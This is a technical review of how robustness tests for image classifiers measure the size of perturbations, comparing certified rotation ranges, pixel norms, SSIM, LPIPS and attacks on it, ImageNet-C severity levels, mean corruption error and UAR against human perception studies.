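A larger rotation angle doesn't always make a task harder. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a place from a new viewpoint, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. Averaged over sixteen models, accuracy was 15% at 135° but 23% at 180°. Increasing the median distance between the wrong options and the right answer from 6.8 to 31.4 metres raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 39% to 85% on otherwise identical trials. Accuracy at a given angle therefore depends on the choice of wrong options as well as the rotation.

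### Certified ranges of parameters

Unlike a search, which can only find failures, certification methods prove that none exist. For geometric changes, the guarantee covers a range of parameters, such as all rotations from −10° to 10°. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, developed one such method, Super-DeepG, to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands.

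The method treats the value of each pixel as a function of the angle and encloses it between two straight lines. To find the lower line, it calculates the pixel's value at several angles and fits a line that touches these values from below. Because the true value might still dip under the line between two of these angles, the method calculates a limit on how fast the value can change and lowers the line enough to rule this out. It finds the upper line in the same way. A standard verification program then checks whether the network gives the right class for every image whose pixel values lie between the lines.

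The lines also enclose many images that no rotation produces, so the check can fail even if the network is robust. Splitting the range into smaller intervals brings the lines closer together, so the method can certify more images for the same network. For one MNIST network and rotations of up to 30° either way, it certified 86 of 100 test digits with 6° intervals and 98 with 1° intervals.

The choice of method can make an even bigger difference. For rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images for a CIFAR-10 network that classified 74% correctly without rotation. FGV, a faster but looser method, never certified more than 23% for the same network. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy and a grid search gives an upper limit, so reporting both shows how much remains uncertain.

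Certified ranges shrink as images become more complex. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not specially trained for rotations. Speed was also an obstacle for DeepG, the older method on which Super-DeepG builds. DeepG took 211 seconds per MNIST digit for the 30° range with 1° intervals, while Super-DeepG takes 0.4 seconds.

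Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues give ranges such as −2 to 2 for scaling without stating a unit. These are probably percentages, because the range includes zero and a scale factor of zero would shrink the image to nothing. If so, the 99% of MNIST digits certified for scaling are certified only against very slight changes in size.

A certified range covers only the operation in the proof, here a rotation about the image's centre with bilinear interpolation. Tilting a real camera also changes what enters the frame. Other researchers have begun to certify more realistic changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, the distortions that a flat surface undergoes when the camera's viewpoint changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) lets several objects in an image undergo different transformations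 at once. Guarantees with more parameters are harder to place on a single axis, and it is more important to state the range of each parameter.

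## Measures meant to match human perception

Testers who limit a perturbation by a pixel norm often assume that people see no difference if the norm is small. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of these assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

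A change with a small Lp-norm can be obvious to a person, and one with a large Lp-norm can go unnoticed. For example, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows a CIFAR-10 image of a dog that looks much like the original after a slight rotation or shift, even though its ℓ2 distance from the original is at least 15.8, over 30 times the usual threshold.

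Changes in colour or texture can also be large without looking wrong. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw pairs of photographs for three seconds, one original and one altered, and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph 48% of the time when its colours had changed and 43% when its textures had, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows only that the altered photographs look natural. Workers might still have noticed a difference if asked whether the two pictures were the same.

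### Small norms and misleading pictures

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm guarantees that two images look alike. They asked 399 people to label 25 images each, either digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unchanged images, a second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount but meant to mislead people as well. For the third group, one of the researchers altered the digits by hand in an image editor, and a search program altered the photographs.

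| Size of the change | Correct labels, unchanged images | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At each of these sizes, the norm doesn't determine whether people still recognise the image. But the sizes for the photographs are large. An ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 threshold and exceeds the smallest distance Risse and colleagues found between classes, and the ℓ∞ size is about three times the usual 8/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would mislabel photographs at today's thresholds, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might prevent the problem.

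The result for digits is harder to dismiss because published attacks changed a similar share of pixels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) produced digits that people labelled differently after changes limited in ℓ0 norm, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with changes limited in ℓ∞ norm.

### When people first notice a change

People usually notice a change long before it makes them mislabel an image. Sen and colleagues therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects. They recruited 68 online workers and kept the data of the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each worker saw 299-pixel-wide photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until it became visible. They tested ten kinds of change per photograph, including two produced by attacks on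 a network.

Each of the other eight changes shifted its chosen colour values by the same number of steps on the scale from 0 to 255, raising dark values and lowering light ones. If s values each shift by a steps, the p-norm of the change is a · s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s and a have the same norm, whatever p is. On the cat, workers noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. No p-norm can account for this difference, because p-norms ignore where the changed values lie.

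The table uses the medians for four changes to the panda. The norms follow from the formula.

| Change to the panda | Steps when noticed (ℓ∞) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| All three values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole photograph | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
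| Largest size divided by smallest | 9.6 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

A perfect measure would give all four changes the same size. The 3-norm comes closest, and it also fitted the researchers' full data best. Workers noticed the change to the central square earlier than the change to the whole photograph, although the whole-photograph change is larger under every norm at the same number of steps. The researchers suspect that the square's edge made the change easier to notice.

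The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits a shift of 8 steps in the central square, and half of the workers noticed a shift of 6 steps or fewer. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 is below that median. Workers could go back to the original photograph at any time, so they probably noticed smaller changes than someone who sees only the altered version would.

### How SSIM compares two images

A perceptual metric is a formula or network meant to score how different two images look to people. One of the best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004. It compares small windows of the two images, for example 7 by 7 pixels:

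1. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the pixel values in each window, and the covariance σ_xy between the two windows.
2. Compare brightness: (2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁).
3. Compare contrast: (2σ_x σ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂).
4. Compare structure: (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_x σ_y + C₃).
5. Multiply the three results, then average the products over all windows.

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual choices are C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ = C₂/2. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM can be used to measure the size of a perturbation.

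Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM depends on what surrounds the changed pixels. Suppose a window has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening it by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998, while independent noise with the same root-mean-square size gives about 0.955. In a smoother window with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same noise gives 0.53. This fits how people usually see grain more easily in a clear sky than in foliage.

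SSIM can still fail in the same two ways as pixel norms. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 between a horse image and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. They also report that a portrait with the actor's face replaced by another actor's scored closer to the original (0.95) than the same portrait with added noise (0.87).

### Disagreement about the alternatives

Sen and colleagues advise against defining small changes by SSIM, by distances between the internal outputs of a network, or by earth mover's distance, which measures how far one image's pixel values would have to move along the brightness scale to match the other's. All of these fitted the workers' judgements less well than the 3-norm did. To compare different measures, they divided each result by the measure's value between the photograph and a black image, then looked at the spread. A different divisor could change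 how the measures rank.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* and recommended replacing norms with perceptual metrics. They applied six attacks at five strengths to twelve ImageNet photographs. In a laboratory, 18 people compared each of the 360 resulting images with its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows the absolute correlation between some of the measures and the average ratings.

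| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

These results only partly support the recommendation. Most apparent distortion, a formula that models human vision, did best, and ℓ∞ was clearly the worst. But ℓ2 ranked the images better than SSIM did. PSNR has the same rank correlation as ℓ2 because, for images of one size, it is the same measurement on a logarithmic scale. Its better linear correlation is therefore not evidence that modelling human vision helps.

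The two experiments also compared different things. Fezza and colleagues used only attacks that follow a network's gradients, at strengths from invisible to very annoying. Over that range, almost any measure of total change will track the ratings. Sen and colleagues compared differently shaped changes at the point where each became visible, which is much harder to capture with a single formula. The ℓ2 norm may therefore be good enough to rank similar noise by strength, but not to match the visibility of noise to that of a change around an animal's eyes.

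### How LPIPS is computed

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by their effect on a neural network trained to classify photographs. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
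2. Divide each list by its Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Divide the numbers in each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large grids don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x).
5. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has a single position, with outputs of 3 and 4 for one image and 4 and 3 for the other. Step 2 turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart.

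The original LPIPS also multiplies the outputs by weights fitted to human judgements, and it adds up squared distances without taking the square root. Without the weights, a distance of 0.5 in the version above corresponds to 0.25 in the original. A published LPIPS threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the name of the network.

### LPIPS as a limit on perturbations

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS, allowing any change with a distance d(x, x′) ≤ ε. They first checked LPIPS against human judgements of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Online workers saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time, so few of them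 were answering carelessly.

The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers when the researchers computed it with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even a network with random weights did better than ℓ2. These are averages for whole attacks, however, so the correlation doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph.

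Searching within an LPIPS limit is harder than searching within a pixel norm because the permitted images form an irregular shape. One of the researchers' methods maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), which is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The method adjusts λ until it finds an image within the limit that gives the classifier a high loss.

They also trained networks on images found in this way. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best such network correctly classified 32.5% of photographs under every one of five other attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG data. Training against ℓ2 perturbations gave 12.3%, and training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave 0.5%. On unchanged photographs, the best network's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. Under the strongest search within an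 LPIPS limit, its accuracy was 2.4%.

### Attacks on LPIPS

Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, small changes to an image can fool it too. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) showed that such changes can make LPIPS rate similar-looking images as far apart and different-looking images as close.

To produce different pictures with a small LPIPS distance between them, they started from one photograph and moved its pixel values towards those of an unrelated photograph. They kept each result's LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. On average, the resulting images were about 16 times as far from the original in ℓ2 distance as the noisy copy, and many looked very different from the original.

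An attack can make similar pictures score as far apart by searching within a small ℓ2 limit for the change that raises LPIPS most. In one experiment with VGG, an image classifier, as the underlying network, this raised the distance to 3.1 times the average between different photographs in the collection. A robustness curve plotted against LPIPS could therefore place a nearly invisible change further out than replacing the whole picture with another.

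Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested a wider range of measures. They used 12,227 sets of three images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions. Everyone asked about a set had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They then altered that version slightly to try to make each measure score the other one as closer. One attack could change every pixel value by up to about 4/255, and another could change only a single pixel. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people before and after the attack.

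| Measure | Before the attack | After small changes to all pixels | After a change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| SSIM | 81% | 38% | 66% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 20% | 17% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 11% | 31% |
| DISTS | 91% | 72% | 31% |

(DISTS also compares network outputs, but uses statistics of the whole image in place of differences at each position.)

LPIPS was among the best measures before the attack and the worst after small changes to all pixels. By the triangle inequality, a change of ℓ2 size a can alter the ℓ2 distance to the reference by at most a, so the attack on ℓ2 could succeed only when the two versions were almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit on how much a pixel change can alter its distances.

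### How well hardened versions work

Kettunen and colleagues propose a fix, E-LPIPS, which applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and reduction in size to both images, calculates LPIPS, and averages the result over many random draws. It also uses more of the network's layers and randomly switches off a few of their outputs. An attack then has to work for nearly all the draws at once. In their first attack, the misleading images moved only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, compared with 16 times under LPIPS. In the second, the distance rose to 0.63 times the average between different photographs, compared with 3.1 times under LPIPS.

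This hardening had little effect on accuracy. E-LPIPS predicted people's choices between two distorted images 69.2% of the time. Two versions of LPIPS scored 68.7% and 70.1%, ℓ2 and SSIM each scored 63%, and people predicting one another's choices scored 73.9%. But a precise distance requires at least 300 draws. Ghildyal and Liu found that E-LPIPS remained vulnerable to images designed to fool ordinary LPIPS. The strongest set of these images reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements, compared with 12% for ℓ2. An attack aimed directly at E-LPIPS might reverse more.

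In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the weights of LPIPS on images altered to mislead it. With ordinary LPIPS, changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value had pushed nearly all their test photographs beyond a distance of 0.5, which they treat as a visible difference. The retrained measure stayed below 0.5 even when the changes were chosen to increase it. For distortions produced by neural networks, attacks still reduced its agreement with people from 83.0% to 75.2%, but they reduced that of ordinary LPIPS more, from 83.5% to 70.0%.

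Low scores don't prove that the repair worked, since a measure that gave every change a low score would also stay below 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that searches limited to 0.5 on the retrained measure cut the accuracy of one of Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks to 0.2%, compared with 9.8% for the same limit on LPIPS. They present this as a stronger attack, but a limit of 0.5 may simply allow larger changes on the retrained measure than on LPIPS. They judged the changes invisible without testing human observers, and they note that the retrained measure has no mathematical guarantees.

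### Directions towards other classes

In many robustness tests, what matters is whether a change alters the correct answer, not whether people can see it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this purpose called projected displacement, which scores a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes.

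For an image x and a training image z of another class, let u = (z − x)/‖z − x‖₂ be the direction from x to z. The score of a perturbation δ is

max over z of max(δ·u, 0) / (½‖z − x‖₂).

The product δ·u is the distance that δ moves the image in the direction of z. Dividing by half the distance to z gives a score of 1 for a perturbation that goes halfway there. The outer maximum picks the training image that gives the highest score. For ImageNet, the researchers use 50 representative images from each class.

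In a two-pixel example, x is at (0, 0) and the only image of another class is at (4, 0). The perturbations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0) all have an ℓ2 size of 2. The first goes halfway to the other class and scores 1, while the other two score 0. With real images, random noise usually scores low because little of it points toward any particular photograph.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the measure with four changes to a photograph of rose hips. All have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, but their scores are 0.38 for altered colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another class. A threshold of 1 can therefore exclude changes that leave the class intact, such as the motion blur. Weather effects exceed it by more, with an average score of 1.53 across 5,000 ImageNet photographs at only the second of five severity levels.

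The researchers don't offer the measure as a replacement for perceptual metrics, because it doesn't necessarily rank changes that preserve the class by how noticeable they are to people. They also don't intend it for detecting images unlike the training data. Much of a robustness curve usually concerns changes that preserve the class, so the measure is a poor general-purpose axis for such a curve.

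The measure can still serve as a filter on permitted perturbations. The researchers took the images that AutoAttack had found at an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 and scaled back the changes with high scores. One ImageNet model's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking that of another model, which rose from 5% to 13%. These accuracies are probably too high, because a search designed for the new limit might find more errors. The filter can also miss a change of class. If no training photograph resembles the new object in the same position, the score may be low even though people see a different object. This may be true of the pineapple that Tramèr and colleagues put in place of a goldfinch.

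### Tolerance ranges from human recognition

Another way to set the range of a test is to measure how much an image can change before people stop recognising what it shows. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022) do this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, on the principle that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the model's either.

They collected recognition data from about 2,000 people for eight common image transformations and used it to set the range that a model must withstand. They put the transformations on a common scale using visual information fidelity, a perceptual metric that estimates how much of the original image's information remains visible. One requirement concerns whether the model's answers stay correct within that range, and another concerns whether they stay the same. They checked 13 trained classifiers against these requirements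 and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

Basing the range on human performance gives a reason for where the horizontal axis ends, which the 8/255 limit lacks. It also permits changes that people easily notice, such as moderate blur, as long as they can still name the object. But a range derived from average performance can include some images that people no longer recognise, and it applies only to the transformations and task in the experiment. People who name the main object in a photograph may tolerate more blur than people who look for a distant pedestrian. The range also doesn't establish how a model should behave in conditions where people fail but a machine might succeed.

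### When a pixel norm is enough

Pixel norms still have practical advantages. They need no trained network or human participants, and a search program can easily keep a perturbation within the limit. Small changes to an image can't distort them much, as the comparison with LPIPS shows. They can also set a minimum standard. A model has a fault if a change too small for people to notice makes it give a wrong answer, even if pixel norms describe human vision badly.

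This defence is sound when the threshold is low enough to preserve the correct answer and the tester only wants to find failures or compare models under the same kind of pixel change. It doesn't apply to thresholds high enough that people see a different digit or object. It also doesn't justify calling every change within the threshold invisible, because that claim has to be tested with people.

A network can also pass the minimum standard but fail on other changes that are equally hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues used their human study to choose attack strengths that people noticed about equally often. At these strengths, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 55.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 4.6% when the attack slightly distorted the shapes in the photograph.

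## Severity levels and matching different kinds of perturbation

Rotation is measured in degrees and pixel change by a norm, but snow, frost and frosted glass have no obvious single measure. Each depends on several settings of the program that simulates it. Testers usually combine these settings into a severity level from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) started this convention with ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

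The 15 types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

With five levels per type, each photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and provide four extra types for development.

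### The settings behind the levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that real corruptions vary in strength, and they describe their range as "negligible to pulverizing", but they give no rule for spacing the levels in between. The settings themselves are in the benchmark's code. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy with these values:

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
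|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness added, large images | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise, large images | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise, 32-pixel images | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| JPEG quality factor, large images | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality factor, 32-pixel images | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

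Brightness rises in equal steps from one level to the next, but the steps in Gaussian noise on large images grow from 0.04 to 0.12. A given level also doesn't describe the same noise at every image size. Level 5 noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph is weaker per pixel than level 2 noise on an ImageNet photograph. There is a case for this difference, because a network can average away more noise in a larger image.

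Two neighbouring severity levels can be practically the same. For motion blur on 32-pixel images, levels 3 and 4 both spread each pixel using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Only the filter's reach grows, from 6 to 8 pixels, but the weights beyond 6 pixels are almost zero. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured a PSNR of 22.7 decibels and an SSIM of 0.79 at both levels on CIFAR-10.

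Sometimes the severity levels do not even form a single ordered scale. One of the four extra corruptions changes colour saturation. On large images, it multiplies the saturation by 0.3 at level 1 and 0.1 at level 2, but by 2, 5 and 20 at levels 3 to 5. The first two levels fade the colours and the other three exaggerate them, so a curve over all five levels combines results for two different perturbations.

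Five severity settings can also leave gaps in the range of image change tested. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each ImageNet-C image differs from its original on a scale from 0 to 1, based on visual information fidelity. The Gaussian blur images covered only 56.4% of the scale, mostly around the middle. They instead drew settings at random from the whole range and sorted the resulting images by measured change.

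### What an ordinal scale permits

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, so the change from level 1 to 2 may differ in size from the change from 4 to 5. If the order within a corruption type is sound, a tester can still compare two models at the same level of that type, or report that a model meets the required accuracy up to level 3 but not at level 4.

The same level also doesn't mean the same strength for different types of corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit the internal representations of image models, found that the accuracy of CLIP, a vision-language model, began to drop visibly at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise. Even corruptions with the same name can differ in strength at the same level. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss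 and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, one from ImageNet-C and the other from research on image quality, and found that their levels don't match.

Some evaluations nevertheless treat the same level as equally severe across perturbation types. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) pools all 15 types at a given level into one test set for CIFAR-10. Pooling is a reasonable way to make a mixed test harder step by step, but the pooled accuracy can hide large differences between types. In tests by Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 74% of photographs with level 5 fog and 40% with level 5 Gaussian noise.

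Researchers also commonly average errors over the levels, and the average depends on which levels they choose. Suppose model A has an error of 250σ percent under Gaussian noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and model B has an error of 22 + 150σ percent. The table compares the ImageNet-C levels with five evenly spaced levels over the same range.

| Level | σ in ImageNet-C | Error of A | Error of B | σ, evenly spaced | Error of A | Error of B |
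|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20% | 34% | 0.08 | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30% | 40% | 0.155 | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45% | 49% | 0.23 | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 65% | 61% | 0.305 | 76.3% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 95% | 79% | 0.38 | 95% | 79% |
| Average | | 51.0% | 52.6% | | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Model A has a lower average error than model B at the ImageNet-C levels but a higher one at the evenly spaced levels. This reversal is possible only because their error curves cross, at σ = 0.22. If one model has the lower error at every strength, it has the lower average however the tester spaces the levels.

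*SwordBench* leaves out level 5, the last severity level, because it often obscures the object. An average that includes images with obscured objects partly measures how well a model guesses.

Measuring the spread of a model's responses over the whole range can reduce the influence of spacing. Liu and colleagues feed a vision network many versions of one photograph and take the radius of the smallest ball that contains all its outputs. Adding intermediate settings can't shrink this ball, and hardly enlarges it once the settings cover the range well. In one test with JPEG compression, five evenly spaced settings gave a radius close to the final value, while random settings required at least 20. The radius still depends on where the range begins and ends.

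### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that some corruptions are harder than others at the same level, and they tried to correct for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. They chose AlexNet, the early image classifier. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate at level s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

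The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7% overall, with 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur, so it improved on AlexNet more under brightness changes than under glass blur. These scores alone don't establish that ResNet-50 makes fewer errors under brightness changes, because AlexNet's own errors differ between the two.

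A low mCE can reflect high accuracy on unchanged photographs, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on unchanged photographs before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this version, meaning that corruption increased its error slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on unchanged photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had the better mCE (73.4%) and the better relative score (92.8%). All three networks are long out of date, but their results show that the two scores measure different things.

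The choice of reference model can change how models rank on mean corruption error, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". It doesn't affect the ranking on a single corruption type, because every model's error is divided by the same number. In the average over types, however, the division gives more weight to the types on which the reference model makes fewer errors. Suppose model C makes 20% errors under brightness and 70% under noise, while model D makes 30% and 58%. D has the lower plain average, 44% against 45%. If the reference model makes 40% errors under brightness and 90% under noise, C has the lower mean corruption error, 64% against 70%.

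### Matching by image similarity

Another approach is to measure how much each corruption changes the image. Becker and colleagues did this for 59 corruption programs, including 19 from ImageNet-C, on the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a standard collection for object detection. For every type and level, they calculated the average PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS between the original and the altered photograph. The ImageNet-C levels were unevenly spaced on these measures, and for some types the measures didn't change steadily with the level. Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and report the measurements beside them, so that readers can see how strong each level is and still compare results with older work.

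Zhang, Prasse and colleagues used such measurements to set the levels in the first place. They wanted to test classifiers on six sensor faults that ImageNet-C doesn't cover:

- randomly scattered dead pixels
- salt-and-pepper noise
- small obstructions such as dust and droplets
- one large masked patch
- missing rows and columns
- a regular grid of missing pixels.

For each fault, the researchers chose five strengths by comparing 500 original photographs with their altered versions. Both PSNR and SSIM had to fall from each level to the next and stay within a range based on ImageNet-C. The targets were a PSNR near 25 decibels and a high SSIM for level 1, and a PSNR of 12 to 14 decibels and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 for level 5. The researchers write that they chose the strengths before evaluating any model, but they also say they calibrated level 5 to reduce accuracy clearly while keeping it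 above chance.

They then tested the six faults together with four ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows some of their results for a classifier that scores each photograph on 2,048 visual concepts and picks a class from these scores. The classifier classified 70% of unchanged ImageNet photographs correctly.

| Corruption | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch masking, level 1 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 65% |
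| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 24.5 | 0.58 | 54% |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56% |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Patch masking, level 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |

The first three rows have almost the same PSNR, but accuracy ranges from 24% to 65%. The mildest fog is a larger change than the strongest motion blur by PSNR, yet the classifier was four times as accurate in the fog. SSIM has the same problem, since level 1 fog, level 5 patch masking and level 5 JPEG compression have similar scores but accuracies of 56%, 47% and 24%.

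Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that severity levels are comparable within a corruption type but don't represent equal difficulty across types. They note that their own sensor faults are often harsher at level 5 than the ImageNet-C corruptions. This is true when harshness is measured by PSNR, but most of the ImageNet-C corruptions reduced the classifier's accuracy more. At level 5, Gaussian noise and motion blur reduced accuracy more than any of the six sensor faults.

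A tester who asks which of several equally large changes does the most damage needs a measure of size that lets accuracy vary, so unequal accuracy isn't proof that the matching failed. But the answer depends on the similarity measure. A patch that covers 30% of the photograph leaves most of the small windows that SSIM compares untouched, so the SSIM stays at 0.67, twice the intended value, while the PSNR drops to 11.8. No patch could have met both targets. PSNR can also overstate the effect of fog, which shifts nearly every pixel even when the object remains easy to see.

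Matching perturbations by their average score also doesn't match them on each photograph. Blur of a fixed strength changes a picture of gravel far more than one of a clear sky. A tester can adjust the strength for each photograph until the perturbed version reaches a target score, but the faults of the score still affect the result.

### Matching by the effect on a model

Testers can also call two perturbations equally large if they do equal damage to a reference model. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, developed this approach for worst-case perturbations of different kinds, including simulated fog and snow, elastic distortion and changes to JPEG data. Their score is called UAR, for unforeseen attack (or adversarial) robustness. They set the sizes for each kind of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet as follows:

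1. Find the largest size at which a network trained against the attack still does about as well as an ordinary network on unchanged photographs. This is the lower end of the range.
2. Find the smallest size that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. This is the upper end.
3. Train networks against the attack at a series of sizes, each double the last. For every test size ε, record the best accuracy that any of them reaches. This is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), of attack A.
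4. Choose the six test sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack at limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the scale from 0 to 255.

A model's score for attack A compares its accuracy at the six sizes with these values:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

A score near 100 means the model does about as well as networks trained against this attack. The table shows how closely the attacks match.

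| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| JPEG | 85.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.8% | 34.8% | 1.1% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |
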